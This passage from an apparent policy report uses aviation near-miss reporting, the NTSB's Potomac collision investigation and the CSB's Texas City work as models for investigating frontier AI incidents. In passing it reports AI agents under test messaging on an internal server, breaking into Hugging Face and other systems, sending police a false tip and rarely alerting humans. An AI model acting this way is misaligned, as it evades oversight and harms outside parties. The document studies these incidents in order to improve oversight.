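Frontier developers could use the same combination. OpenAI's responders saw agents exchanging messages on an internal server on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue. If a review group had included a regulator and someone chosen by the staff, one of them might have questioned that decision. A copy of the report sent to an outside recipient could also have warned other developers. But the group would have needed to meet within days, because the breach of Hugging Face began two weeks later.

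### Would the model work for AI?

Kris Shrishak (2023), a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed that AI developers and deployers report near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system based on aviation's. Shrishak argued that catalogues built on press coverage do not prevent incidents. A near-miss report could record how someone prevented the harm, which journalists seldom learn.

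*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary US reporting hub at NIST, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. NIST sets standards and, like NASA, does not enforce rules. Companies, researchers and members of the public could all report, and could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Contributors might get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data if they agreed to share their own reports in redacted form. This would reward developers for taking part. ASRS does not need this incentive because it offers pilots protection from the FAA.

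The aviation waiver has no obvious counterpart for AI staff. A pilot holds a certificate that the FAA can suspend, so a promise not to suspend it is valuable. An AI engineer usually has no licence to lose and has more to fear from an employer, whom the aviation waiver does not bind. Croxton and colleagues recognised this and called for legal protection against retaliation as well as a trusted host. A waiver could still appeal to a developer that would otherwise face a fine for the event.

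Lawmakers would then have to decide what to exclude. Aviation protects a pilot who breaks an altitude rule without causing an accident. The nearest equivalent is a control incident that harms nobody outside the company. The takeover of OpenAI's server could therefore qualify for protection, while the break-in at Hugging Face would be excluded, as an accident is in aviation. Aviation also requires that the violation be inadvertent, such as misreading a chart. That condition would be harder to apply to AI, because OpenAI's staff deliberately restarted their tests on 7 July, wrongly believing that they had closed the gaps. A waiver that excluded every deliberate decision would discourage reports about the choices that others most need to learn from, so it would be better to exclude only people who knew they were breaking a rule.

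#### Few developers to hide among

ASRS received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots in February 2026. Without the airline and flight number, one of these reports could have come from many different crews. An engineer who had reported the messages on OpenAI's server would have been much easier to identify, because other developers could probably have guessed the company and OpenAI could have looked up who had seen the alert.

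The recipient could publish fewer details about the incident. An alert to check whether agents under test could leave messages on shared servers would have been useful to developers even without a date, a model or an account of how staff responded. The recipient could also wait for a similar report from another developer and combine the two, but waiting would be dangerous if the hazard were urgent. Either method would give outside researchers less detail than NASA's public database does.

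The legal bar on using reports as evidence matters more for AI than for aviation because de-identification will sometimes fail. Even if everyone had guessed where an engineer's report came from, a regulator still could not use it. The regulator could act on facts obtained independently, as the FAA can. But neither this bar nor a waiver of fines would protect the engineer from dismissal.

#### Sharing the danger

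Pilots have a personal reason to care about near misses, since they are, as Reynard notes, "usually the first at the scene" of an accident. An engineer who lets a faulty storage agent reach customers may never meet the people who go without insulin, and reporting the fault could delay a product that colleagues have spent a year building.

The system's figures offer some support for this concern. Pilots and flight attendants filed 84% of the reports in February 2026, while controllers, mechanics and dispatchers filed about 9%. But these groups differ in size, and many controllers have their own reporting programme, so shared danger may explain little of the gap. Those last three groups still filed 759 reports, which shows that people who stay on the ground will report.

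Reporting habits can also change. In March 1996, cabin crew, mechanics, military personnel and others together filed only 33 of 2,568 reports, and NASA was trying to involve more cabin crew and mechanics. Thirty years later, flight attendants alone filed 1,302 reports in a month. They already shared the danger of flying in 1996, so that danger can't have been enough to make them report. NASA sends reporters a thank-you letter and its latest safety newsletter, because people stop reporting when nothing seems to come of it. An AI channel could copy this feedback cheaply, and it may matter more to engineers, who have less personal reason to report.

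#### The missing witness

ASRS asks the people involved in an event why they acted as they did. In a control incident, the closest equivalent to the pilot is the AI agent, which files no report on itself. Wijk and colleagues found that the OpenAI agents rarely considered alerting a human. The engineer, like a controller watching a radar screen, can report only what the monitoring shows. Anthropic's staff, for example, could not have reported the false tip sent to Philadelphia police until they discovered it.

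People affected by an agent can fill part of the gap, but may not understand what they have seen. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is little work on supporting voluntary reporters who lack technical knowledge. Telephone calls like NASA's might help. If a medical wholesaler reported only that its orders had vanished, an analyst could ask which software had access to the disk and when the files disappeared.

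Questioning the agent would be less useful than calling a pilot about a misread chart. Anthropic's first account of its break-ins showed the risk of relying on a model's explanation of itself. The later resampling gave better evidence, but it required the transcripts and the model. An AI reporting channel therefore could not copy NASA's practice of destroying the originals. It could delete the engineer's name, but someone would have to preserve the agent's logs and the exact model version.

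A voluntary report cannot force a developer to hand over that evidence. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis wants the European Union to follow aviation in separating incident reports from liability and creating independent authorities to investigate.

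## Aviation accident investigators and the 2025 Washington collision

Confidential reports to NASA are voluntary, but after a crash, accident investigators can demand evidence. They follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is responsible for the annex. Under paragraph 3.1, which appears in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators may pursue blame, but only in separate proceedings, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015).

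The rule affects which questions investigators ask. On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter flew above the height limit on its route near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, and collided with an airliner. Radar records for the previous 13 months showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along that stretch of river had exceeded the limit at some point. An inquiry into blame might have stopped at the helicopter's pilots, and punishing them would have done little to keep other crews below the limit.

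### How an investigation works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, according to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes aviation rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. The NTSB says it is independent because the FAA may be partly at fault in a crash. The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms.

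After a major accident, the NTSB sends a "go team" to the site. One investigator takes charge, and others each lead a group on one subject, such as engines or air traffic control. Specialists at headquarters read the flight recorders. A large investigation can involve more than 100 technical experts from as many as a dozen organisations, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. If the event turns out to be a crime, the FBI or local police take over.

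Federal rules require the aircraft's operator to preserve wreckage and records until the board takes custody of them, and federal law lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents. The outside team that studied the Hugging Face breach had no such power.

Annex 13 sets a target of 30 days for a preliminary report, which gives the early facts without determining the cause. The NTSB released its preliminary report on the Washington collision after 41 days. The working groups then write factual reports, which the board places in a public docket of evidence. The board may also question officials at a public hearing. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), told Congress that FAA managers in the Washington case had to sit apart from their subordinates because of concern that the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

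The staff then draft a final report. At a public meeting, board members discuss the draft with the staff, then vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. ICAO's target for the final report is 12 months, a long time by the standards of AI releases. A country that misses this target must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident, according to an ICAO fact sheet.

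### Companies under the board's control

Investigators need help from the companies they are investigating, because few outsiders know an aircraft as well as the firm that built it. The NTSB therefore designates some organisations as parties to the investigation. The FAA is a party by law, and the NTSB chooses the others, which usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. Under the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties may send technical experts but not lawyers, and these experts report to the NTSB. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. They may propose their own findings, which go into the public docket.

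A manufacturer that expects lawsuits has a reason to steer investigators away from its parts, and its engineers may know about a fault that nobody else would think to ask about. Having several parties in the investigation helps, because a pilots' union has reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilots. The research organisation RAND recommended ways to strengthen the process in *Safety in the Skies*.

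The Hugging Face inquiry reversed this arrangement because OpenAI set the inquiry's terms. Under a party system, OpenAI and Hugging Face would both have lent experts to an inquiry that neither controlled. OpenAI could still have disputed the findings, but in a public document.

The NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) notes that federal law also bars using any part of the board's accident report in a civil suit for damages. The board's regulations apply this bar to the report containing its conclusions, and courts may still admit the investigators' factual reports. Victims can sue, but they have to prove fault without relying on the board's opinion. This gives a company's engineers less reason to fear that helping the board find a cause will lose their employer a lawsuit.

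### The collision over the Potomac

American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was arriving from Wichita with 64 people aboard. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac River to evaluate its pilot's use of night vision goggles. It was following Route 4, an FAA helicopter route along the east bank with a height limit of 200 feet.

The controller asked the jet to switch to runway 33, which planes approach across the river. A helicopter over the east bank at 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a plane on the normal descent to that runway, and the gap would be smaller farther out over the water.

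Keeping the aircraft apart depended on the helicopter pilots' eyesight. The controller told them about the jet, and the instructor pilot said it was in sight and asked for "visual separation", which made the helicopter crew responsible for avoiding it. But the instructor had not positively identified the jet, which was one of five planes approaching in the dark. Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before the collision, which killed all 67 people on the two aircraft.

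### What the records already showed

Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial planes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. This happened about 13 times a day, or in 1.6% of the airport's 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings.

Not all of these encounters were near misses. The count came from radar, which does not show whether the pilots could see each other, and a helicopter most of a mile away on a clear day may pose no danger. In 85 cases, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The threshold determines whether a safety office can keep up with the reports. Few offices could investigate 13 encounters a day at one airport, but the 85 closer encounters, spread over 39 months, average about two a month.

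Several other sets of records contained warnings. The FAA and industry pool some of their data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which had more than 250 participants in 2024.

| Record | Who could use it | What it showed near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-based risk data | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS | 15,214 close encounters, October 2021 to December 2024 |
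| Radar flight paths on two helicopter routes | FAA air traffic staff | About 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet |
| Airline pilots' reports to employers | Airlines and ASIAS | 85 reports of close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS | 90 reports of close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 |
| Confidential reports to NASA | Anyone | 33 reports of close calls, 1988 to 2024 |
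| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None, October 2019 to February 2025 |

Some of the reports to NASA closely resembled the accident. One pilot landing on runway 33 described a helicopter whose crew said they had the plane in sight and then seemed to turn into its path. In April 2024, another pilot reported passing about 300 feet above an unseen helicopter and suggested separating the traffic better. NASA published these warnings in its database, but the helicopter route was not moved.

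### Why nobody acted

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, "The data was there. It wasn't effectively analyzed" (WTOP, *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route*, 2025). Homendy more harshly called the failure "stronger than an oversight" (Air Force Times, *Safety board calls to end helo flights*).

The problem was partly that each organisation saw only some of the evidence. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data. Its pilots filed no reports of close calls near the airport, although they told investigators that they felt comfortable raising concerns. PSA could read its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's radar data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners, since a helicopter without the same equipment receives no alarm. When one operator found out,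 it changed its procedures, so telling the other party about a near miss was useful even without a regulator's involvement.

One of the indicators that people watched was misleading. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. It did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of the 257 tracked. But the system gives no such instructions to a plane descending below 900 feet, and planes landing on runway 33 were well below that height when they crossed Route 4, where a collision was most likely.

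Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport as potential risks, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers focused mainly on whether anyone had broken a rule, and aircraft could pass dangerously close without breaking one because visual separation was legal.

The controllers in the airport's tower understood the danger better. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and a working group of controllers then proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They made similar proposals in later years. Members recalled that senior FAA managers gave them no explanation when the FAA did not adopt the proposals. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

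Pilots and controllers had reported near misses, and people with local knowledge had analysed the risk correctly and proposed a remedy, but the managers who controlled the route did not have to respond. They did have to review the route every year, but the FAA could not produce a record of any such review for the Washington chart. This requirement was of little use because nobody outside the responsible office checked whether managers had met it.

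AI developers could easily repeat this failure with much larger records. Anthropic's transcripts contained evidence of a January 2026 break-in that nobody there noticed until August. A law requiring developers to send near-miss reports to the government would also need to specify who must read them, which events require an answer, and who checks that the answer arrived. The NTSB recommended similar changes for aviation, asking the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and notify everyone involved while the evidence still exists.

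### From urgent recommendations to final findings

The board made its first recommendations long before it had determined the cause. On 11 March 2025, it called the existing separation between helicopters and planes "an intolerable risk to aviation safety". It urged the FAA to close the stretch of helicopter Route 4 beside the airport whenever planes were landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15, which is the same strip in the other direction. It also asked for an alternative route for the police and Coast Guard helicopters that needed to pass through the area.

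The FAA had already restricted helicopters temporarily. On 14 March, three days after the board's request, it removed that stretch of the route from its charts, going further than the board had asked. Controllers had first proposed a similar change more than a decade earlier. The 67 deaths probably did more than the board's prestige to persuade the FAA, but the board offered a specific fix when the FAA was under the most pressure to accept one.

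On 27 January 2026 the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Its statement of probable cause listed the FAA first, and an investigator employed by the FAA would have had to list its own employer first to reach the same conclusion. The board found that the FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, failed to review the route and the data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively, an overloaded tower team, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters.

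Even the NTSB did not get all the information it wanted. ASIAS relies on companies to share data voluntarily, and under a 2012 agreement its executive board must approve every NTSB request for that data and anything the NTSB publishes from it. The NTSB received only limited, aggregated data from the companies. Homendy also reported that the FAA repeatedly failed to supply information, sometimes after agreeing to.

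These limits resemble OpenAI's control over what METR could publish. They are understandable, because airlines might stop contributing if their data became public. But the NTSB had other sources of evidence, and it could criticise the FAA's lack of cooperation without the FAA's permission. A body that investigates AI incidents would likewise need its own legal right to logs, because developers that pool near-miss data voluntarily will probably demand similar limits.

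### A board that can only recommend

The NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But by law the transportation secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department, and give reasons for any refusal. The board then grades the response. In September 2026 it judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses on the Washington collision unacceptable, as Matt Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*.

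One of the disputed recommendations concerns ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. In the board's simulations, it could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The board had told the FAA in 2008 that the equipment would improve safety immediately. Congress ordered the FAA in 2012 to begin writing a requirement for the equipment in some airspace, then repealed the order in 2018. After a collision between two sightseeing planes in Alaska in 2019, the board recommended the equipment for air tours and other small commercial flights. In November 2024, less than three months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate.

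Private companies have sometimes been more responsive than the regulator. After two midair collisions in 2015, the board asked the FAA and three firms that run control towers to use those accidents as examples in controller training. All three firms satisfied the board by 2019. The FAA offered other training instead and eventually declined to include the examples. In 2023 the board closed its recommendation to the FAA as "unacceptable action".

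The risk around Reagan National has also continued after the investigation. In August 2026 a passenger jet came too close to the president's helicopter, and Skores found that similar problems persisted despite some changes (*A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter*, 2026). In November the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for stronger safety oversight, according to Ryan's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (2026). AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that a committee had also found an unresolved conflict over the required altitudes on helicopter routes.

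The main argument against letting the investigator enforce its own recommendations, even with this record, is that people speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. The same argument favoured sending pilots' reports to NASA. The controller on duty, for example, told investigators about feeling "a little overwhelmed" shortly before the collision, which would be much riskier to admit to an agency deciding whether to suspend a licence. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, credits the no-blame rule and investigators' independence with giving them access to crucial evidence.

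The Washington case supports this argument only in part. Some FAA staff spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. They feared retaliation from their employer, and the board's lack of enforcement power could not protect them. The FAA itself withheld information even though the board could not fine it. A promise not to punish may persuade an individual to talk, but an organisation also has its reputation and budget to protect, so investigators still need the power to compel evidence.

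The best arrangement for AI would probably pair an investigator that can demand logs and testimony but cannot impose fines with a separate regulator that can order changes. Aviation already has both, but its weakness is that the regulator can refuse the investigator's recommendations. Lawmakers could require an AI regulator to adopt urgent recommendations temporarily unless it published evidence that doing so would cause more harm. Under such a rule, the board's advice to the FAA on Route 4 would have taken effect even without Duffy's support. But the rule would have helped the controllers who wanted to move the route after the 2013 near miss only if the board had also investigated that incident and taken up their proposal.

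## Chemical plant near misses, Texas City and the Chemical Safety Board

Federal law has required US chemical plants and oil refineries to investigate their own near misses since 1992. It does not require them to send the results to anyone outside the company, so a plant can collect years of warnings without acting on them. That happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180.

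### Why a low injury rate says little

Process safety means preventing rare but large releases of flammable, toxic or explosive material. Personal safety means preventing everyday injuries such as falls, cuts and burns. Handrails and gloves reduce those injuries but don't stop a tank from overfilling, so a plant's injury rate can improve for years while its alarms and valves deteriorate.

Counting major accidents doesn't help much either, because there are too few of them. Suppose one refinery has a major explosion every 100 years on average and another has one every 1,000 years. If the average number per year is *λ* and stays constant, the chance of getting through *t* years without an explosion is

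$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

The dangerous refinery has a 90% chance of going ten years without a major accident and the safer one has a 99% chance, so a decade without a major accident barely helps an inspector tell them apart.

Precursors are much more informative. If the dangerous refinery overfills a tower five times a year and the safer one once every two years, the chance of a year without an overfill is 0.7% at the first and 61% at the second. But this comparison works only if both refineries record their overfills equally well.

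The same problem applies to frontier AI. A low rate of complaints about wrong answers is weak evidence that an agent will not break out of a test environment, because different safeguards prevent wrong answers and breakouts.

### What a plant must investigate, and whom it must tell

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, wrote the main rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The rule appears in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, and applies to plants that hold more than a set amount of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine.

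Suppose a valve sticks at one of these plants at noon on Monday, and an operator happens to notice and shuts off the flow minutes before a tank overflows. Nothing escapes, but the employer must still investigate because the event "could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release. The investigation must begin within 48 hours, by noon on Wednesday. The team must include at least one person who knows the process and, if a contractor's work was involved, an employee of that contractor. Its report must describe what contributed to the event and make any recommendations. The employer must document its response, review the report with every worker whose job it affects, and keep it for five years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the same 48-hour limit in a parallel rule, eCFR's *Incident investigation*.

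An employer can't use trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information from its investigators, but it can require them to sign confidentiality agreements. A rule for AI developers could include the same terms, since developers often cite confidentiality when they limit what an investigator may see.

The rule is much weaker on independence. The employer decides whether the stuck valve was serious enough to count, chooses the team and receives the report. Nobody has to send the report to OSHA inspectors unless they ask for it. The employer must audit its compliance every three years, but it may use its own staff. Five years is also a short time to keep reports on accidents that may happen once in several decades. The employer must keep the plant's hazard analysis for the life of the process, and the analysis has to cover earlier events with catastrophic potential, but it can include only those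 that someone recorded.

A separate rule requires operators to notify the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) of releases that do serious harm. Congress created the CSB in 1990 and modelled it on the NTSB. Congress also told the agency to write a reporting rule, as CSB guidance explains. The CSB did not finish it until February 2020 (J. J. Keller's *CSB finalizes chemical incident reporting rule* (2020)), a year after a federal court ordered it to.

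Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Reporting an accidental release*, 2023), a plant's owner has eight hours to report any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. An owner who has already reported the release to the National Response Center can send the CSB that report's number instead of filling out a second form. Healey found that few US agencies offer a similar option for cyber incidents.

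The eight-hour deadline runs from the release, even if the owner discovers it later. This works for chemicals because people usually notice a release that kills somebody. An AI developer under the same rule would often miss the deadline before knowing it had anything to report, as Anthropic's late discoveries show.

The CSB would never hear about the stuck valve, since it hurt nobody and damaged nothing. The agency publishes summaries of the releases that owners report to it, so other plants can learn from a fatal accident. But the records of near misses that might have helped prevent the accident mostly remain in company files.

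### The warnings at Texas City

The CSB's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), traces the accident to a 170-foot tower used in making petrol. While restarting the tower after maintenance, operators pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid should have been about 6.5 feet deep. A gauge that covered only the bottom of the tower showed about 8 feet and falling when the true level was 158 feet, and a separate alarm failed to sound.

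The liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel whose chimney opened directly into the air. It shot out of the top and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, probably when an idling truck ignited it. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, one of which stood 121 feet from the drum. They had no part in the restart, and nobody had warned them about it.

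The same drum had released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004, and liquid had risen too high in the tower during most earlier restarts. The refinery did not learn from these incidents. In 1992, when another company owned the site, OSHA cited a similar drum there as unsafe but withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour, but BP chose a cheaper option.

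Managers had also received several blunt assessments that BP had commissioned or written. A company audit in 2003 found the refinery's equipment in poor condition. Consultants who surveyed more than 1,000 workers in late 2004 reported that they had never seen a site where the fear of dying at work was so real. A safety plan written the week before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

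Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, yet its recorded injury rate that year was the lowest in its history. The CSB concluded that BP had relied on this rate as a sign of safety while cost-cutting and pressure to produce weakened the plant. It also found that some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and that some workers feared retaliation if they reported problems.

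Texas City therefore differs from a case in which a developer softens a red-team report before publication. The people BP asked to examine the refinery were candid, and their readers had the authority to act, but nobody outside the company could demand a response. If OSHA had received reports of the eight releases, it would have had strong grounds for reopening its 1992 complaint about the drums. The CSB's present reporting rule would not have required BP to report any release that injured nobody and did little damage.

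### The Baker Panel

In August 2005, five months after the explosion, the CSB issued its first urgent recommendation, asking BP to set up an independent panel to examine safety management and culture at its North American refineries. BP agreed and appointed James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to lead the panel, which had 11 members and published its report in January 2007.

BP convened the panel and paid for its review, but the CSB had publicly described what a credible panel would need. It asked for an outside chair, employee representatives, and experts from other dangerous fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It also asked BP to give the panel full access to records and staff and to publish the report. BP could have refused any of this, but only by openly rejecting a request from an agency that was still investigating the deaths.

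The panel's membership made a lenient review less likely. One member monitored refinery safety for the United Steelworkers union, and another, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an expert on accidents in complex systems. The panel visited all five of BP's US refineries, surveyed their workforces and interviewed hundreds of people. It could therefore compare BP's records with what workers said, whereas the researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach depended largely on transcripts that OpenAI selected.

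The panel did not investigate what caused the explosion, but the CSB was doing so at the same time and could subpoena BP's documents and witnesses. Without the CSB's investigation, the omission would have been serious. The panel also knew that a federal report was coming, which would embarrass its members as well as BP if they overlooked an obvious failure. A commissioned review of an AI incident would likewise be much more trustworthy if a public body with legal powers were also investigating it.

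The panel found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of process safety, and that all five refineries, not just Texas City, had serious weaknesses. It asked BP's directors to appoint an independent monitor who would report to them every year for at least five years. BP agreed and chose Duane Wilson, a member of the panel.

The commissioned panel had accepted a scope that covered only refineries, so it never assessed how BP managed offshore drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working on a BP well, killed 11 people. A wider review might not have prevented that disaster, but this gap shows why customers of an AI developer should be wary if the developer presents an outside review of one product as evidence about the whole company.

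### Who checked the repairs

BP promised to stop using the dangerous type of blowdown drum at its US refineries and spent heavily on repairs at Texas City. At the CSB's request, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published guidance in 2007 on keeping trailers away from hazardous equipment. OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections the same year.

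OSHA had also fined BP $21.3 million in 2005, in a settlement that required the company to correct hazards at Texas City. When inspectors returned in 2009, they concluded that BP had not corrected many of those hazards, and OSHA proposed further penalties of about $87 million. BP disputed the penalties but agreed in 2010 to pay $50.6 million for the uncorrected hazards.

By then, BP had received recommendations from both the panel and the CSB, and Wilson was reporting regularly to BP's directors. The CSB can record that a company has ignored its advice, but like the NTSB it can't fine anyone, so OSHA had to impose the penalties for unfinished repairs.

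### Four tiers of warning

The CSB also recommended that the API and the United Steelworkers write a standard for measuring process safety. The union withdrew in 2009 after disagreements about the drafting process, and the API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. It sorts indicators into four tiers, from releases that do serious harm down to weaknesses in a plant's routine upkeep.

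| Tier | What it measures | Chemical example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A leak injures a worker badly enough to miss work | An agent breaks into another company's systems |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak injures a worker, who needs treatment but misses no work | An agent opens a customer's disk against orders but changes nothing |
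| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens safely because pressure is too high | A monitor stops an agent that is trying to reach the internet |
| 4 | Upkeep of safeguards | An inspection of critical equipment is overdue | Nobody has read the logs of a high-risk test on time |

At Texas City, the high liquid levels during earlier restarts would have belonged in Tier 3, and the overdue repairs to the tower's instruments in Tier 4. A manager who tracked those two tiers would have seen warnings that did not show up in the injury rate.

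The standard calculates a rate for the first two tiers by dividing the number of events by the hours worked and multiplying by 200,000, which is roughly a year's work for 100 people:

$$\text{Tier 1 rate}=\frac{\text{Tier 1 events}}{\text{hours worked}}\times 200{,}000$$

A refinery with three Tier 1 events in 4 million working hours has a rate of 0.15 per 200,000 hours. For AI, test runs would be a more useful measure than staff hours, because one engineer may supervise thousands of agents. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000. But a developer that searched its logs carelessly would find fewer break-ins and report a lower rate, so an outsider would have to check how it had counted.

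The API's standard recommends public reporting for Tiers 1 and 2 and leaves Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside the company. This is reasonable because refineries define Tiers 3 and 4 to suit their own equipment, so comparing refineries on them could mislead. But it also keeps the most useful early warnings inside the organisation that may be ignoring them. A frontier developer could send its equivalent of Tier 3 and 4 figures to an outside body that would keep them confidential but could ask why a number had changed.

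### A small agency with slow reports

TribLive reported that the CSB had just over 40 employees in January 2026 and that companies tend to adopt its guidance even though it cannot force them to. The CSB has issued more than 1,000 recommendations. Private companies do not have to answer the ones they receive, but the EPA and the Department of Labor must answer theirs within 180 days, twice as long as the transportation secretary gets to answer the NTSB.

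The Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) members approve its investigation reports, so unfilled seats can delay its work. By law the board should have five members, appointed in the same way as the NTSB's, but it had only one from May 2020 until late 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* describes a growing backlog of investigations, dating back to 2016, that the CSB did not clear until December 2023.

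These delays can hold back lessons for years. The CSB published its final report on the April 2018 explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, in December 2022. Its Texas City report had taken two years, but it issued the urgent recommendation that led to the Baker Panel after only five months. An AI investigator with limited staff could likewise warn other developers quickly and take longer over the full account of the cause.

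### The attempt to close the CSB

President Trump has repeatedly asked Congress to stop funding the CSB. In 2025 the White House wanted the agency to begin closing before that fiscal year ended (AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year*, 2025). Congress instead gave it $14 million for fiscal 2026 in a bill that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15 (Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). Trump signed the bill on 23 January 2026.

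The White House then tried again to eliminate the agency's funding. The agency had to publish the new request itself, and CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* proposes $0. In May, a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have provided $8.235 million, about 41% less than the year before.

Two fatal accidents that spring made the proposal harder to defend. In April, a chemical leak at the Ames Goldsmith plant in West Virginia killed two workers. On 26 May, a storage tank failed in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). By July, the House had raised its funding figure to $14 million, according to *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board* (2026), from the office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, whose district includes Longview.

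The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill on 12 November. A stopgap measure funds the government through 11 December (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). In early December, therefore, the CSB had survived the 2026 proposal but still had no settled budget for the rest of the fiscal year.

The White House argues that the CSB duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, disagrees in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. He says the two regulators mainly look for broken rules, while the CSB also looks for causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue or a change of management. The Texas City case supports his view. OSHA could fine BP for violations, but no regulation required the company to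 track the warnings later classified as Tiers 3 and 4, so an inspector looking for violations had little reason to ask about them. The White House could give OSHA that broader job, but OSHA would then sometimes have to investigate its own failures, such as the 1992 citation it withdrew.

The dispute also shows the limits of the CSB's independence. Earlier in 2026, the agency called the administration's plan to weaken the EPA's chemical accident rules "a significant step backwards". Trump had been trying to end its funding since 2017, so the criticism does not explain the proposal. But an investigator that depends on an annual budget may hesitate to criticise the government that proposes it. A compulsory levy on frontier developers would give an AI investigator steadier funding, provided neither the developers nor the White House could withhold the money after an unwelcome report.

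### Europe's shared accident database

The European Union has a shared database of major chemical accidents, eMARS, which the European Commission's research centre runs, but it has no counterpart to the CSB that sends investigators across the bloc. Under the Seveso III Directive of 2012, plant operators report major accidents to their national authority, which must add those that meet set criteria to eMARS within a year.

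Some of these criteria depend on the size of a release, not the harm it causes. An accidental discharge counts if it involves at least 5% of a quantity that the directive sets for each substance. For chlorine, that quantity is 25 tonnes, so a leak of 1.25 tonnes qualifies even if it harms no one. In the United States, the operator would have to report the same leak to the CSB only if it killed or seriously injured someone or did $1 million in damage.

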